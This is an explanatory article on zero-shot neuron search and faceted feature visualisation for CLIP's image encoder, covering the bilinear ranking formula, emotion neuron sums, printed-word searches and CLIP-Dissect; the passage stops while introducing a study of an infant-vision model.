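# Zero-shot neuron search and faceted feature visualisation: finding a neuron from a text description and drawing the different things it responds to

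## What are neurons in an image network, and why are they hard to find and to explain?

Zero-shot neuron search and faceted feature visualisation are two methods for studying the individual units, or neurons, of an artificial neural network that processes images. Zero-shot neuron search takes a concept described in words and returns the neurons that respond to it, with no training for that concept. Faceted feature visualisation takes a neuron and synthesises pictures of what activates it, one for each kind of image, such as faces, text or buildings. Gabriel Goh, a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, developed both while investigating CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, by Goh, Chris Olah and colleagues, presented the results in the online journal Distill on 4 March 2021. Goh built the search first, to find neurons quickly,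 and then developed faceted feature visualisation, starting from a technique by Olah that pushes several synthesised pictures of one neuron to differ from each other.

### Layers, neurons and activations

An image network is a stack of layers. The first layer takes the colours of the pixels as input, and every later layer takes the outputs of earlier layers. A neuron is one unit of a layer. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. That output is the neuron's activation for the image. Training adjusts the weights until the network as a whole does its task well. Nobody decides what each neuron should respond to, so researchers have to find that out after training.

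A convolutional network applies each neuron's weights at every position in the image. This produces a grid of activations, high where a certain pattern occurs and low elsewhere. The meaning of "neuron" varies between papers. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) uses "neuron" for a single cell of the grid and "channel" for the full grid. In the work on CLIP, a neuron is the whole channel, and its response is summed or averaged over the grid to give a single number.

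In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. In an early layer they found neurons that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each to a different orientation. In a later layer they found one that responds to dog heads whichever way the dog is facing. They treated these descriptions as claims that needed defending, and acknowledged that many researchers suspected that image networks react mainly to texture and that people misread the neurons that seem easy to interpret.

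### CLIP and its two encoders

InceptionV1 learned from a fixed list of categories, whereas CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) learned from captions. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images with their accompanying text from the internet and trained two networks on them together. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a text encoder turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs (32,768 in practice), scales every embedding to length one, and computes the dot product of each image embedding with each text embedding. Because of the scaling, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, so it measures how nearly they point the same way. Training raises the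 $N$ dot products that belong to true pairs and lowers the other $N^2 - N$.

Write $u_i$ for the embedding of image $i$, $v_j$ for that of text $j$, and $t$ for a scale that the model also learns. The scores and the loss that training minimises are then

$$s_{ij} = e^{t}\, u_i \cdot v_j, \qquad L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right].$$

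The left-hand logarithm measures how well the model picks out the caption of image $i$ from all the captions in the batch, and the right-hand one measures how well it picks out the image for caption $i$ from all the images. Radford and colleagues first trained a model to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned too slowly.

Because images and texts share one embedding space, a description can replace labelled examples. To sort photographs of dogs by breed, one embeds a phrase such as "a photo of a boxer, a type of pet" for each breed, then assigns each photograph to the phrase with which it has the largest dot product. This is called zero-shot classification because it uses zero labelled examples. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy, compared with 11.5% for an earlier zero-shot system. In effect, the text encoder turns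 descriptions into the weights of a new classifier, and zero-shot neuron search uses those weights to find neurons.

Radford and colleagues trained eight main CLIP models, five of them with a convolutional image encoder. Goh and colleagues studied four models and concentrated on the mid-sized RN50x4, a version of the standard convolutional design ResNet-50 scaled up to use about four times the computation. It takes images of 288 by 288 pixels. Its last convolutional layer has 2,560 neurons, each with a 9 by 9 grid of activations, because the network shrinks each side of the image 32-fold. A step called attention pooling then takes a weighted average over the grid positions and converts the result into an embedding of 640 numbers. The 2,560 neurons are therefore the last ones before the model compares the image with text, and Goh and colleagues drew their catalogue from this layer.

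### The Spider-Man neuron

Unit 244 of that layer responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume. It also responds to comic-book drawings of the hero, to spider-themed icons, and to images of the word "spider", as on a poster or in black letters on a white background. The image encoder processes all of these without any input to the text encoder. Radford and colleagues had noticed early on that CLIP was learning to recognise printed words, though unevenly. Their best model identified 90% of the words in one benchmark of words cropped from photographs, but only 51% of the numbers in another, built from street-view images.

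Goh and colleagues call a neuron multimodal if it responds to the same subject in photographs, in drawings and as written words. They knew of no such neurons in earlier image networks. They contrast these neurons with one in InceptionV1 that responds to photographs of people's faces, but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

The comparison behind the name comes from neuroscience. For *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded from eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. One unit in the hippocampus of one patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman (but not to other Catwomen), and to her written name. When OpenAI announced the CLIP findings, it called the resemblance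 between this unit and the Spider-Man neuron remarkable.

It is, but the 2005 paper itself gives reasons not to rely on it too heavily. Of 993 units recorded, 132 responded to at least one picture, and only eight of those responded selectively both to an individual and to the matching name. Each session showed only 88.6 pictures on average, so nobody could know what else might have activated a cell. Quian Quiroga and colleagues suspected that each cell might represent more than one class of images.

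Researchers can test an artificial neuron on millions of pictures, and doing this with CLIP shows that these neurons also activate, more weakly, for things associated with their main subject. The Spider-Man neuron, for example, also responds to other heroes and villains from the films and comics. Neuroscientists sometimes speak of "concept neurons", but Goh and colleagues avoid the term because it invites people to read too much into the artificial ones. They prefer to think of each neuron as the visual counterpart of a topic in a collection of texts.

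### Dataset examples and feature visualisation

The most direct way to establish that a neuron responds to Spider-Man is to run a large set of images through the network, record the neuron's activation for each, and look at the images with the highest values. These are the neuron's dataset examples, and Michael Petrov and Goh discovered unit 244 by looking at them. Dataset examples are real pictures and can be very varied, and images further down the ranking show what activates the neuron only moderately. Their weakness is that things occur together in real pictures. If all the top images for a neuron showed Spider-Man in front of skyscrapers, the neuron might respond to the costume or to the skyline, and we could not tell which from the ranking alone.

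Feature visualisation gets round this by making the picture from scratch. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, state the goal as a formula, here with $a(x)$ for the neuron's activation on image $x$:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_x \,\bigl(a(x) - R(x)\bigr).$$

The term $R(x)$ is a penalty on images that look unnatural. The search for $x^{*}$ begins with random noise. The network processes the noise and produces some activation, probably a low one. Backpropagation, the procedure that normally computes how to change a network's weights, then computes how a small change in the colour of each pixel would alter the result. The program changes every pixel slightly in the helpful direction,

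$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \eta\,\nabla_x\bigl(a(x_k) - R(x_k)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step, and starts over with the new image. The network's weights stay as they were throughout. After some 2,500 rounds, in the settings that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used, the noise has become a picture.

Without $R$ or a substitute, the optimisation produces a fine-grained, meaningless pattern that still makes the neuron respond strongly. Such patterns are related to the adversarial examples used to fool image classifiers. Methods for preventing them are called regularisation. One method penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, though this also suppresses real edges. Another shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly at random before every step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up; Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted by up to 16 pixels and rotated by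 up to five degrees. A third uses a second model that has learned what natural images look like. This gives the most lifelike results, but makes it unclear which details come from the neuron and which from the second model.

Synthesising a picture is worth the effort because it shows a causal link. Everything in the picture is there because it raised the neuron's activation or because the regularisation favoured it, whereas a skyline in a photograph may simply have been behind the hero. Olah and colleagues regard synthesised pictures and dataset examples together as already quite strong evidence, since the examples can catch a second kind of stimulus that the synthesised picture misses.

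### Too many neurons, and too much in each

Both tools start from a neuron. Someone who starts from a concept instead has to go through RN50x4's 2,560 last-layer neurons to find which one responds to it. At a minute each, that takes about 43 hours for one layer of one model. The work also does not carry over to the next network, even if a group could get through all of one model's neurons, as Distill suggested when it invited researchers to join a project on InceptionV1 and judged its roughly 10,000 neurons "still on a scale that a group effort could attack". Goh and colleagues found that the people and regions with their own neuron vary from one CLIP model to another, so each model needs a new search. Browsing is also a poor way to answer a specific question. OpenAI hoped that interpretability tools would help people discover harmful associations in a model before they cause trouble, and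 that requires being able to look up a particular neuron rather than finding it by chance.

The other difficulty is explaining a neuron once it has been found, because one neuron can respond to very different kinds of image. Nguyen and colleagues describe a "grocery store" neuron, which has to activate for rows of vegetables and also for a shopfront seen from the car park. Each kind of image is a facet of the neuron. Ordinary feature visualisation produces one picture, which tends either to mix the facets into nonsense or to show only one of them. In early experiments that Nguyen and colleagues cite, restarting from different noise usually produced the same picture. Nguyen and colleagues also found that neurons in higher layers have more facets than those in lower layers, which makes the problem worse at the top of CLIP. A neuron there may respond to a photograph of a man in costume, an ink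 drawing and a printed word, which have almost no pixels in common and can't be merged into one sensible image.

Researchers had proposed remedies before 2021. Nguyen and colleagues started the optimisation from an average of similar real images instead of noise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert added a term that rewards differences within a set of pictures, but it sometimes produced stray eyes and other artefacts. Faceted feature visualisation instead lets the researcher choose the facet by supplying example images of it.

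A neuron can have several facets and still respond to one concept, as when the costume, the drawing and the word all concern Spider-Man. A polysemantic neuron responds to unrelated things. A common example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualisation produces a coherent cat's head with whiskers and, separately, the chrome and corners of a car. This is evidence against a hidden common feature, such as the slight resemblance between headlights and eyes. Olah and colleagues attribute such neurons to superposition, in which a network spreads a feature over many neurons, presumably to fit in more features than it has neurons. "Cat" and "car" would both be correct descriptions of this neuron, but a text search that matched one would not reveal the other.

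Goh and colleagues checked 50 neurons from CLIP's last convolutional layer by hand and classed nine as polysemantic. That is 18%, but the sample is small, so the figure is rough. It is also sometimes hard to decide whether a neuron is polysemantic. One CLIP neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which are unrelated subjects with similar spellings, and Goh and colleagues could not rule out that the overlap is a coincidence.

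## How does zero-shot neuron search get from a sentence to a neuron in CLIP?

Zero-shot neuron search lets researchers find a neuron without browsing. One matrix multiplication turns the text encoder's embedding of a description into a score for every neuron in CLIP's last convolutional layer. Goh and colleagues use the name only in their article's author contributions, which don't explain how the search works. Readers have to infer the procedure from the section on language, which describes deriving a weight for every neuron from a piece of text and then looking for the neurons that contribute most to it.

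### How CLIP turns a grid of activations into one embedding

Call the list of all the neurons' activations at position $i$ of the grid the vector $x_i$. To combine these vectors into one embedding, the attention pooling layer first averages the $x_i$ and multiplies the average by a matrix $W_q$, which gives a vector known as the query. It also multiplies each $x_i$ by a matrix $W_k$, which gives a key for that position. The better a position's key matches the query, the larger the weight $A_i$ that the position receives, and a softmax function keeps the weights positive and makes them add up to one. Finally the layer multiplies every $x_i$ by a matrix $W_v$, takes the weighted sum, and multiplies it by a matrix $W_o$ to get the embedding $y$:

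$$y = W_o \sum_i A_i W_v x_i = W_o W_v \sum_i A_i x_i.$$

The second form is possible because $W_v$ is the same at every position. It shows that the image affects $y$ both through the activations $x_i$ and through the weights $A_i$, which depend on the activations. If the weights were fixed, each neuron would push the embedding in the same direction for every image, and we could find the neurons for a sentence by checking which ones push towards the sentence's embedding.

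Goh and colleagues get rid of the second dependence by ignoring spatial structure. Suppose every position holds the same vector $x_{\text{img}}$. The weights add up to one, so $\sum_i A_i x_i = x_{\text{img}}$ whatever the individual weights are, and

$$y = W_o W_v\, x_{\text{img}}.$$

The real layer also adds constants that are the same for every image. Real images differ from place to place, and Goh and colleagues admit that the approximation is "somewhat extreme". They defend it by arguing that it keeps the essential structure and that many other models trained by matching pairs have the same structure.

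Some support came from work on a different task. In *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*, Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021) tried to make CLIP outline the objects in a picture. They moved the output matrix inside the sum, so that every position gets its own embedding, $W_o W_v x_i$. They then deleted the query and the keys and compared each position's embedding directly with the text embeddings of class names. Their method, MaskCLIP, gave reasonable outlines with no training, including for Batman and the Joker. The outlines are far from precise, though. In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman (2025) ran MaskCLIP with the larger model RN50x16 on PASCAL Context, a benchmark of everyday scenes, and the predicted and true regions overlapped by 22.8% on average. But the method could not work at all unless the fixed matrix $W_o W_v$ carried the meaning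 of the activations into the space where CLIP compares images with text.

### A score for every neuron

If we write $x_{\text{text}}$ for the text embedding and $W$ for the transpose of $W_o W_v$, the approximation turns the dot product of the image and text embeddings into $x_{\text{img}}^T W x_{\text{text}}$. Goh and colleagues divide by the lengths of the two vectors and arrive at

$$\text{logit} = \frac{x_{\text{img}}^T\, W\, x_{\text{text}}}{\|x_{\text{img}}\|\,\|x_{\text{text}}\|}.$$

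The numerator is bilinear, meaning it is linear in either the image activations or the text embedding when the other is fixed. In RN50x4, $W$ has 2,560 rows and 640 columns. Each row is one neuron's output direction, the direction in which that neuron moves the image embedding. The product $W x_{\text{text}}$ is a list of 2,560 numbers, each the dot product of one neuron's output direction with the text embedding. Sorting the list from highest to lowest ranks the neurons.

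This needs no images and only about 1.6 million multiplications, which is trivial for a computer. Searching for another concept takes only another sentence. The wording still matters, because "crane" alone could mean the bird or the machine. A researcher who is unsure how to phrase a query can average the embeddings of several phrasings. Because the calculation is linear, this gives the average of their separate scores.

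OpenAI compares the result to a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a network's activations. A probe for dogs also gives each neuron a weight, but training it requires labelled photographs with and without dogs, whereas $W x_{\text{text}}$ requires only a sentence. One of the probes Goh and colleagues trained classified ImageNet pictures using an average of three neurons per category, and had the correct category among its top five guesses 56.4% of the time. That accuracy is low for a classifier but surprisingly high for so few neurons, which suggests that individual neurons in this layer hold enough information to be worth searching for.

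What happens to the denominator? The length of the text embedding is the same for all neurons, so it can't change their order. The length of $x_{\text{img}}$ is more awkward, because raising any active neuron also makes the vector longer, which reduces the logit. Writing $w$ for $W x_{\text{text}} / \|x_{\text{text}}\|$, the effect of small changes in the activations is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{logit}}{\partial x_{\text{img}}} = \frac{1}{\|x_{\text{img}}\|}\left(w - \frac{x_{\text{img}}^T w}{\|x_{\text{img}}\|^2}\,x_{\text{img}}\right).$$

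The term $w$ gives the ranking. The correction after it points along $x_{\text{img}}$ itself, which is only one direction in a space of 2,560 dimensions, and this is why Goh and colleagues say that the bilinear term governs the response in most directions. The correction matters mainly for a neuron that already dominates the image. (CLIP itself divides by the length of $y$, so the formula simplifies here too.)

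### A small example with three neurons

Suppose embeddings have two numbers instead of 640, the layer has three neurons, and the embedding of a sentence is (0.8, 0.6). Neuron A's output direction is (0.9, 0.4), so its score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.96. The table shows the scores of all three neurons, and each score multiplied by the neuron's activation on one image.

| Neuron | Output direction | Score for the sentence | Activation on the image | Contribution |
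|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| B | (0.1, −0.2) | −0.04 | 3 | −0.12 |
| C | (0.3, 0.5) | 0.54 | 2 | 1.08 |

Neuron A is the best match for the sentence whatever the image, because the scores don't depend on the image. On this image, though, C contributes more than twice as much as A because it is four times as active. B is the most active neuron but makes a small negative contribution. Together the neurons produce the image embedding (1.35, 0.6), whose cosine with the text embedding is 0.97, so the model would treat the image and the sentence as a close match, mainly because of C. The scores therefore identify which neuron stands for the concept, while the contributions explain why CLIP matched this image to this sentence.

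The example also shows a weakness of using a plain dot product. C points almost as directly towards the sentence as A does, with a cosine of 0.93 compared with 0.97. Most of the gap between their scores, 0.54 and 0.96, arises because A's output direction is longer. But this length is partly arbitrary. If we doubled a neuron's activations and halved every weight applied to them, the network would behave exactly as before, but the neuron's score would halve. Goh and colleagues point out, in connection with their plots, that activations have an arbitrary scale. Dividing each score by the length of the neuron's output direction solves the problem, and Bu and Gandelsman rank neurons by cosine in this way.

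### From a neuron back to text

The same matrix also works in the other direction, since a neuron's row of $W$ gives the text embedding that would match it best. CLIP cannot turn that embedding back into words, because its text encoder only converts words to embeddings. A program also cannot adjust text smoothly, as feature visualisation adjusts the colours of pixels. Goh and colleagues therefore search for the text by hill climbing, which makes small changes to a candidate and keeps those that raise its score. The author contributions list this as text feature visualisation, another of Goh's tools.

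For a neuron that responds to shocked faces, one of the resulting texts begins "omg!" and has the word "shocked" in a string of nonsense. One text for the happiness neuron reads "love a smile like this !" and ends in what looks like a username. The texts for a neuron that responds to jail mention inmates and corrections. None of the texts is a proper sentence, and they are full of hashtags, emoji and broken words. They resemble social media captions, which may reflect the captions CLIP learned from.

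The method is most useful when pictures leave a neuron's role unclear. One neuron responds most strongly to question marks but also contributes to CLIP's representation of "curious". Another responds mainly to jail and also contributes to "persecuted". The texts that best match each neuron help explain both its main and secondary roles.

Goh and colleagues say they cherry-picked the published texts from a set of 28, so the texts show what the method can produce at its best but not how often it fails. OpenAI released text visualisations for every neuron in RN50x4 through Microscope, its online catalogue of neurons, so other people can look at unselected results. The forward and reverse searches also use the same $W$, so if a neuron ranks first for "shocked" and its best text also contains "shocked", the second finding adds little to the first.

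### Emotions as sums of neurons

The most detailed use of these text-derived weights in the article concerns emotions. CLIP has dozens of neurons that respond to particular emotions, whether in people's faces, in animals, in drawings or in printed words. English has far more emotion words than that, and yet CLIP can also recognise the rarer emotions. Goh and colleagues wanted to know how. (The author contributions list the tools for this work separately from zero-shot neuron search, but both seem to rest on $W x_{\text{text}}$.)

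They took their words from the feeling wheel, a 1982 chart of emotions, and put each word into three templates. For jealousy, the prompts were "i am feeling jealous", "Me feeling jealous on my face" and "a photo of me with a jealous expression on my face". For each prompt they computed $W x_{\text{text}}$, which they call an attribution vector, and labelled it with the emotion word.

Goh and colleagues then ran a sparse logistic regression, which learns to predict the emotion word from its attribution vector, under a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The few neurons left with nonzero weights are those that best distinguish one emotion word from the others. If they had just taken the highest-scoring neurons for each word, the top of every list would probably have included neurons for faces in general, because all the prompts mention a feeling and most mention a face. Finally, they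 removed by hand the neurons that respond to bigrams, or pairs of adjacent letters or words.

This left short sums of neurons. "Bored" is relaxed plus grumpy, "jealous" is success plus grumpy, and "surprised" is celebration plus shock. "Interested" is question mark plus heart, while "inquisitive" is question mark plus shocked. "Intimate" is soft smile plus heart minus sick, so activity in the sickness neuron counts against the word. Some of the neurons aren't for emotions. A lightning neuron is part of "powerful", a painting neuron is part of "creative", a destruction neuron is part of "let down", and a neuron that responds to the years 2000 to 2012 is part of "embarrassed".

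Other sums were more troubling. The sum for "accepted" included a neuron for LGBT symbols, the one for "confident" included a neuron for overweight people, and the one for "pressured" included a neuron for Asian culture. A neuron that responds to content about mental illness contributed to "stressed", "anxious" and "mad". Goh and colleagues took these as signs that CLIP uses spurious correlations to caption people's expressions. They wouldn't have found these links by looking at neurons one at a time, because each link only appears when a word's embedding is compared with the neuron's output direction.

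To see all the words at once, Goh and colleagues applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates every attribution vector as a mixture of a few shared patterns. With two patterns, they roughly recovered the two axes psychologists often use for mood, pleasantness and intensity. With seven, they nearly recovered a familiar list of basic emotions (happy, surprised, sad, bad, disgusted, fearful and angry), but in place of disgust they got a group related to affection, containing "valued" and "loving" but also "lonely" and "insignificant". This resemblance to psychology is hard to interpret because every vector in the analysis is a text embedding multiplied by the same matrix. The pattern may come from how captions use emotion words and be weak evidence of how the image encoder handles faces.

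The sums also need careful interpretation, because each emotion word had only three prompts and there were 2,560 neurons to choose from. Many different sets of neurons could probably tell the words apart, and the penalty selects one small set among them. "Bored = relaxed + grumpy" is therefore one adequate sum, and others might work as well. The names on the right-hand side are also human labels, and the sums were cleaned by hand, which makes them look tidier than the regression's output.

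Goh and colleagues knew that their approximations were inexact, so they ran one direct check. For each sum they published, they took the top neuron, fed the image encoder a blank image, artificially raised that neuron's activation in the last layer, and let the rest of the network run as usual. In every case the logit for the emotion word went up. This is causal evidence, since it uses CLIP's actual attention layer and not the simplified formula. But the test is lenient, because a blank image looks much the same at every position, which is the situation in which the approximation holds. They also checked only the top neuron of each sum, and tested only whether the logit rose, not by how much. Later work on emotion neurons has made interventions more central. In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026)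 altered such neurons in models that process sound and found that the effects grew steadily with the strength of the intervention.

### Searching with pictures of words

A cruder way to look up a neuron by name uses neither the text encoder nor $W$. CLIP can recognise written words in images, so one can render a word as an image, feed it to the image encoder and see which neurons activate. Goh and colleagues did this with English dictionary words, and looked at the words that activated each neuron most alongside its dataset examples and synthesised images.

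Hough, Liu and Ryan (2021), in *clip enrichment circuits*, describe the steps for RN50, a smaller CLIP model with 2,048 neurons in its last layer. They drew the word "Trump" on a 224 by 224 pixel image and averaged each neuron's activations over all positions. The neuron with the highest average turned out to detect text of any kind. To correct for this, they drew the meaningless string "eeeeee" and subtracted its activations from those for "Trump". The neurons with the largest differences had a meaningful connection to the word. They repeated the process for the 10,000 most common English words and built two tables, one listing the most active neuron for each word and the other listing the top word for each neuron.

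Goh and colleagues ran into the same problem and subtracted the average activations over 10,000 words. CLIP does associate terrorism with Muslims, but a search without this baseline would have greatly exaggerated the association. Before the subtraction, the activations for pictures of the words "Terrorism" and "Muslim" had a cosine similarity of about 0.98, mostly because both pictures show black letters on a white background. After it, "Terrorist" and "Muslims" had a similarity of 0.52, which was still the highest they observed between "Terrorist" and any word not containing "terror".

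Even with a baseline, spelling gets mixed up with meaning. In an ordinary word embedding, which learns from text alone, the nearest neighbours of "France" are other countries, such as Austria and Belgium. In CLIP's activations for pictures of words, the nearest neighbours of "France" include "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis", "Les" and "Des". Some neurons in the last layer respond to strings of letters, such as the ending "-ing", and activate for words that only look alike. Top words can also mislead in other ways. Hough and colleagues found a neuron in RN50 that responds mainly to pictures of hats, but the printed words that activate it include "famous" and "savage" as well as "cap".

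The method is quick and good enough for a rough count. Goh and colleagues used it to estimate how many neurons represent places. For 64 of the 2,560 neurons in RN50x4 (2.5%), all five top words were names of places, nationalities or currencies. This count excludes neurons whose words are only indirectly geographical, such as "hockey" for Canada, so they estimated the true share at around 4%, or as high as 8% on a looser definition.

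The two kinds of search have different limits. Searching with pictures of printed words measures neurons' responses without approximation, and it works in any layer. But it finds only neurons that respond to print, and only with writing that CLIP can interpret. Goh and colleagues found no case in which the model connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning. A picture of the sentence "a photo of me with a jealous expression on my face" also shows letters rather than a face, whereas the text encoder's embedding of the sentence should match a photograph of a jealous face. When both searches lead to the same neuron, the evidence is better than either search gives alone, because they have little in common beyond the layer they examine.

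### What the approximation discards

Bu and Gandelsman show what the formula $W x_{\text{text}}$ leaves out, by writing down the pooling layer exactly. The layer first adds the average over all positions as an extra entry in the list, and then adds a learned vector to each entry to mark its position. It also has several attention heads (48 in RN50x16), each with its own matrices and its own weights over the positions. If $z_{i,n}$ is the value for neuron $n$ in entry $i$, $a_i^h$ the weight that head $h$ gives to that entry, and $w_{n,h}$ the direction in which head $h$ sends neuron $n$, the image embedding is

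$$y = \sum_n \sum_h \Bigl(\sum_i a_i^h\, z_{i,n}\Bigr) w_{n,h}.$$

If all entries were alike, the inner sum would be the same for every head, and neuron $n$ would always push along the sum of its $w_{n,h}$, which is its row of $W$. In real images, one head may attend to a place where the neuron is active while another attends elsewhere. The mixture of directions then varies from image to image, so the neuron has no single output direction.

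To test how much that matters, Bu and Gandelsman found the single direction that best fitted each neuron's largest contributions across 1,000 images, restricted the neuron to that direction, and measured CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. For RN50x16, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 66.9%. With two directions per neuron it was 69.0%, and with four it was 70.0%. For the largest convolutional model, RN50x64, a single direction reduced accuracy from 73.9% to 71.0%. When they gave each combination of a neuron and a head its own direction, accuracy didn't drop.

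A loss of three or four points suggests that one direction per neuron captures most of what CLIP uses, which supports the search method. The result may slightly overstate that support, because Bu and Gandelsman fitted their directions to the neurons' actual behaviour, while the search takes its directions straight from $W$, and those could fit worse. Bu and Gandelsman also didn't test RN50x4.

The attention weights are also far from even. In RN50x16, the pooling layer consistently gives an extremely large weight to the last position in the grid, a pattern called an attention sink. Bu and Gandelsman switched off neurons one at a time and found that fewer than 18 of them control the size of this weight. Those neurons can change the embedding by shifting attention between parts of the image. A ranking by $W x_{\text{text}}$ doesn't measure this effect, because $W$ contains no attention weights.

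Searching over pairs of neurons and heads, instead of single neurons, sometimes separates things that a neuron combines. Neuron 624 in RN50x16 responds to butterflies, and its pairing with head 21 responds most strongly to butterflies on clothing. But the phrase "butterfly clothing" matched the direction of this pair much less well than "butterfly" did, so a search for the more accurate description could easily have missed the pair. Bu and Gandelsman had to find such cases by looking at the images, using ChatGPT to help compare them.

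Ranking the layer's 2,560 neurons by score always puts one first, even if the query is gibberish or the layer has no neuron for the concept, as seems to be the case for San Francisco. A better formula would not change this. The score also has no threshold above which a match is genuine. Comparing a neuron's score with its scores for unrelated sentences will expose some false matches, such as a neuron that ranks high for everything, but finding out whether a neuron responds to the concept requires tests on images.

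## How can neurons be searched by text in networks that were never trained on text?

The ranking by $W x_{\text{text}}$ works because CLIP's last layer feeds into a space that the image encoder shares with a text encoder. Most image networks have no such space. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet outputs scores for 1,000 numbered categories, and none of its matrices connects a neuron to the word "spider". To search such a network by text, researchers use a second model, usually a version of CLIP, to relate its neurons to words.

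The network being studied and CLIP have only images in common. Researchers run a set of pictures, called probing images, through the network and record which ones activate each neuron. CLIP measures how well those pictures fit a description. Researchers can combine the activations with CLIP in three main ways: comparing a neuron's activations over all the pictures with CLIP's scores for a word, turning the pictures that activate the neuron most into a single CLIP embedding, or having a model write a description of every neuron and searching the descriptions.

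### Matching activations with CLIP's scores

Network Dissection, a 2017 method, had already matched neurons to concepts without CLIP. It used Broden, a collection of images in which every pixel is labelled with the concepts it shows. A neuron got the label "dog" if the region where it was active overlapped enough with the region labelled "dog". The threshold was low, as the overlap only had to exceed 4% of the total area covered by the two regions. However, adding a concept meant labelling more pixels.

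*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP instead of the labelled pixels. The method takes the network, $N$ unlabelled probing images and a list of $M$ concepts. Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English words as the concepts. The method has three steps.

1. CLIP embeds every image and every concept. The dot products form the concept-activation matrix $P$, with $P_{ij} = I_i \cdot T_j$ for image $i$ and concept $j$. The column for "spider" then shows how well each of the $N$ images fits that word.
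2. The network under study processes the same images. For neuron $k$, the activations on each image are averaged over the grid, which gives a vector $q_k$ with one number per image.
3. A similarity function compares $q_k$ with each column of $P$, and the best-matching concept becomes the neuron's label.

Accuracy depends heavily on the similarity function. Oikarinen and Weng tested several on the output neurons of a ResNet-50, where the right answer is known because each neuron stands for one ImageNet category. With the ImageNet validation images and the 1,000 category names as concepts, cosine similarity named 15.9% of the neurons correctly, and soft weighted pointwise mutual information, the function they chose, named 95.0% correctly. They suspect that cosine similarity puts too much weight on images that barely activate the neuron. A spider neuron barely activates on most pictures, and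 small differences in its activation between a picture of a boat and one of a chair have nothing to do with spiders.

The better function is easiest to understand from its simpler version, which uses only a fixed set $B_k$ of the images that activate neuron $k$ most. CLIP, used as a classifier, gives each image $x$ a probability $p(t\mid x)$ for concept $t$. (This is a softmax over the image's row of $P$, so the probabilities of all listed concepts add up to one.) Multiplying these probabilities over $B_k$ gives the probability that all the top images show $t$. In logarithms,

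$$\text{wpmi}(t,k) = \sum_{x \in B_k} \log p(t\mid x) \;-\; \lambda \log p(t).$$

Here $p(t)$ is the average of the same product over all the neurons in the layer, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The score is high if the concept fits this neuron's top images much better than those of other neurons. A word like "photo" fits everything, so the second term cancels most of its advantage.

The weakness of this version is that somebody has to fix the size of $B_k$ in advance, although the probing images may contain hundreds of good examples for one neuron and a handful for another. The soft version replaces the fixed set with a probability $\pi_k(x)$ that image $x$ belongs to it:

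$$\text{soft-wpmi}(t,k) = \sum_{x} \log\bigl(1 + \pi_k(x)\,(p(t\mid x) - 1)\bigr) \;-\; \lambda \log p(t),$$

with $p(t)$ softened in the same way. If $\pi_k(x)$ is one, the image counts fully, as before. If it is zero, the logarithm is zero and the image has no effect. Oikarinen and Weng let $\pi_k$ fall in a straight line from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and set it to zero for the rest. This also limits the damage from a single mismatch. Even if CLIP gives an image no chance of showing a spider, the image multiplies the product by $1 - \pi_k(x)$ and not by zero. The top image can therefore shrink it at most 500-fold, and the hundredth about 33-fold.

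Computing the score for every neuron and concept produces a table with one row per neuron and one column per concept. To label a neuron, we find the highest score in its row. To search for a concept, we rank the neurons by the scores in its column. Within a column, $p(t)$ is the same for every neuron in a layer, so it doesn't affect their ranking, which depends only on how well the concept fits each neuron's hundred top images. The score uses the ranks of those images rather than the sizes of their activations, so the arbitrary scale of activations doesn't affect it, as it does when ranking by $W x_{\text{text}}$.

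A new query needs one new text embedding and one new column in $P$, and the recorded activations can be reused. Its score also depends partly on the other concepts on the list, because the probability is divided among them. If the list contains "tarantula", the score for "spider" will be lower, probably by more for some neurons than for others.

### Finding a neuron for "rug" in a model of infant vision

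Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, used CLIP-Dissect to look up neurons in this way. They studied CVCL, a model that other researchers had trained on head-camera video of one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months. CVCL learned to match 600,285 frames with 37,500 transcribed adult utterances, much as CLIP learns to match pictures with captions. Its text encoder therefore covers only words that the child heard. Ke and colleagues used the neurons they found to test whether the image encoder had also learned to recognise things that nobody had named, such as rugs.

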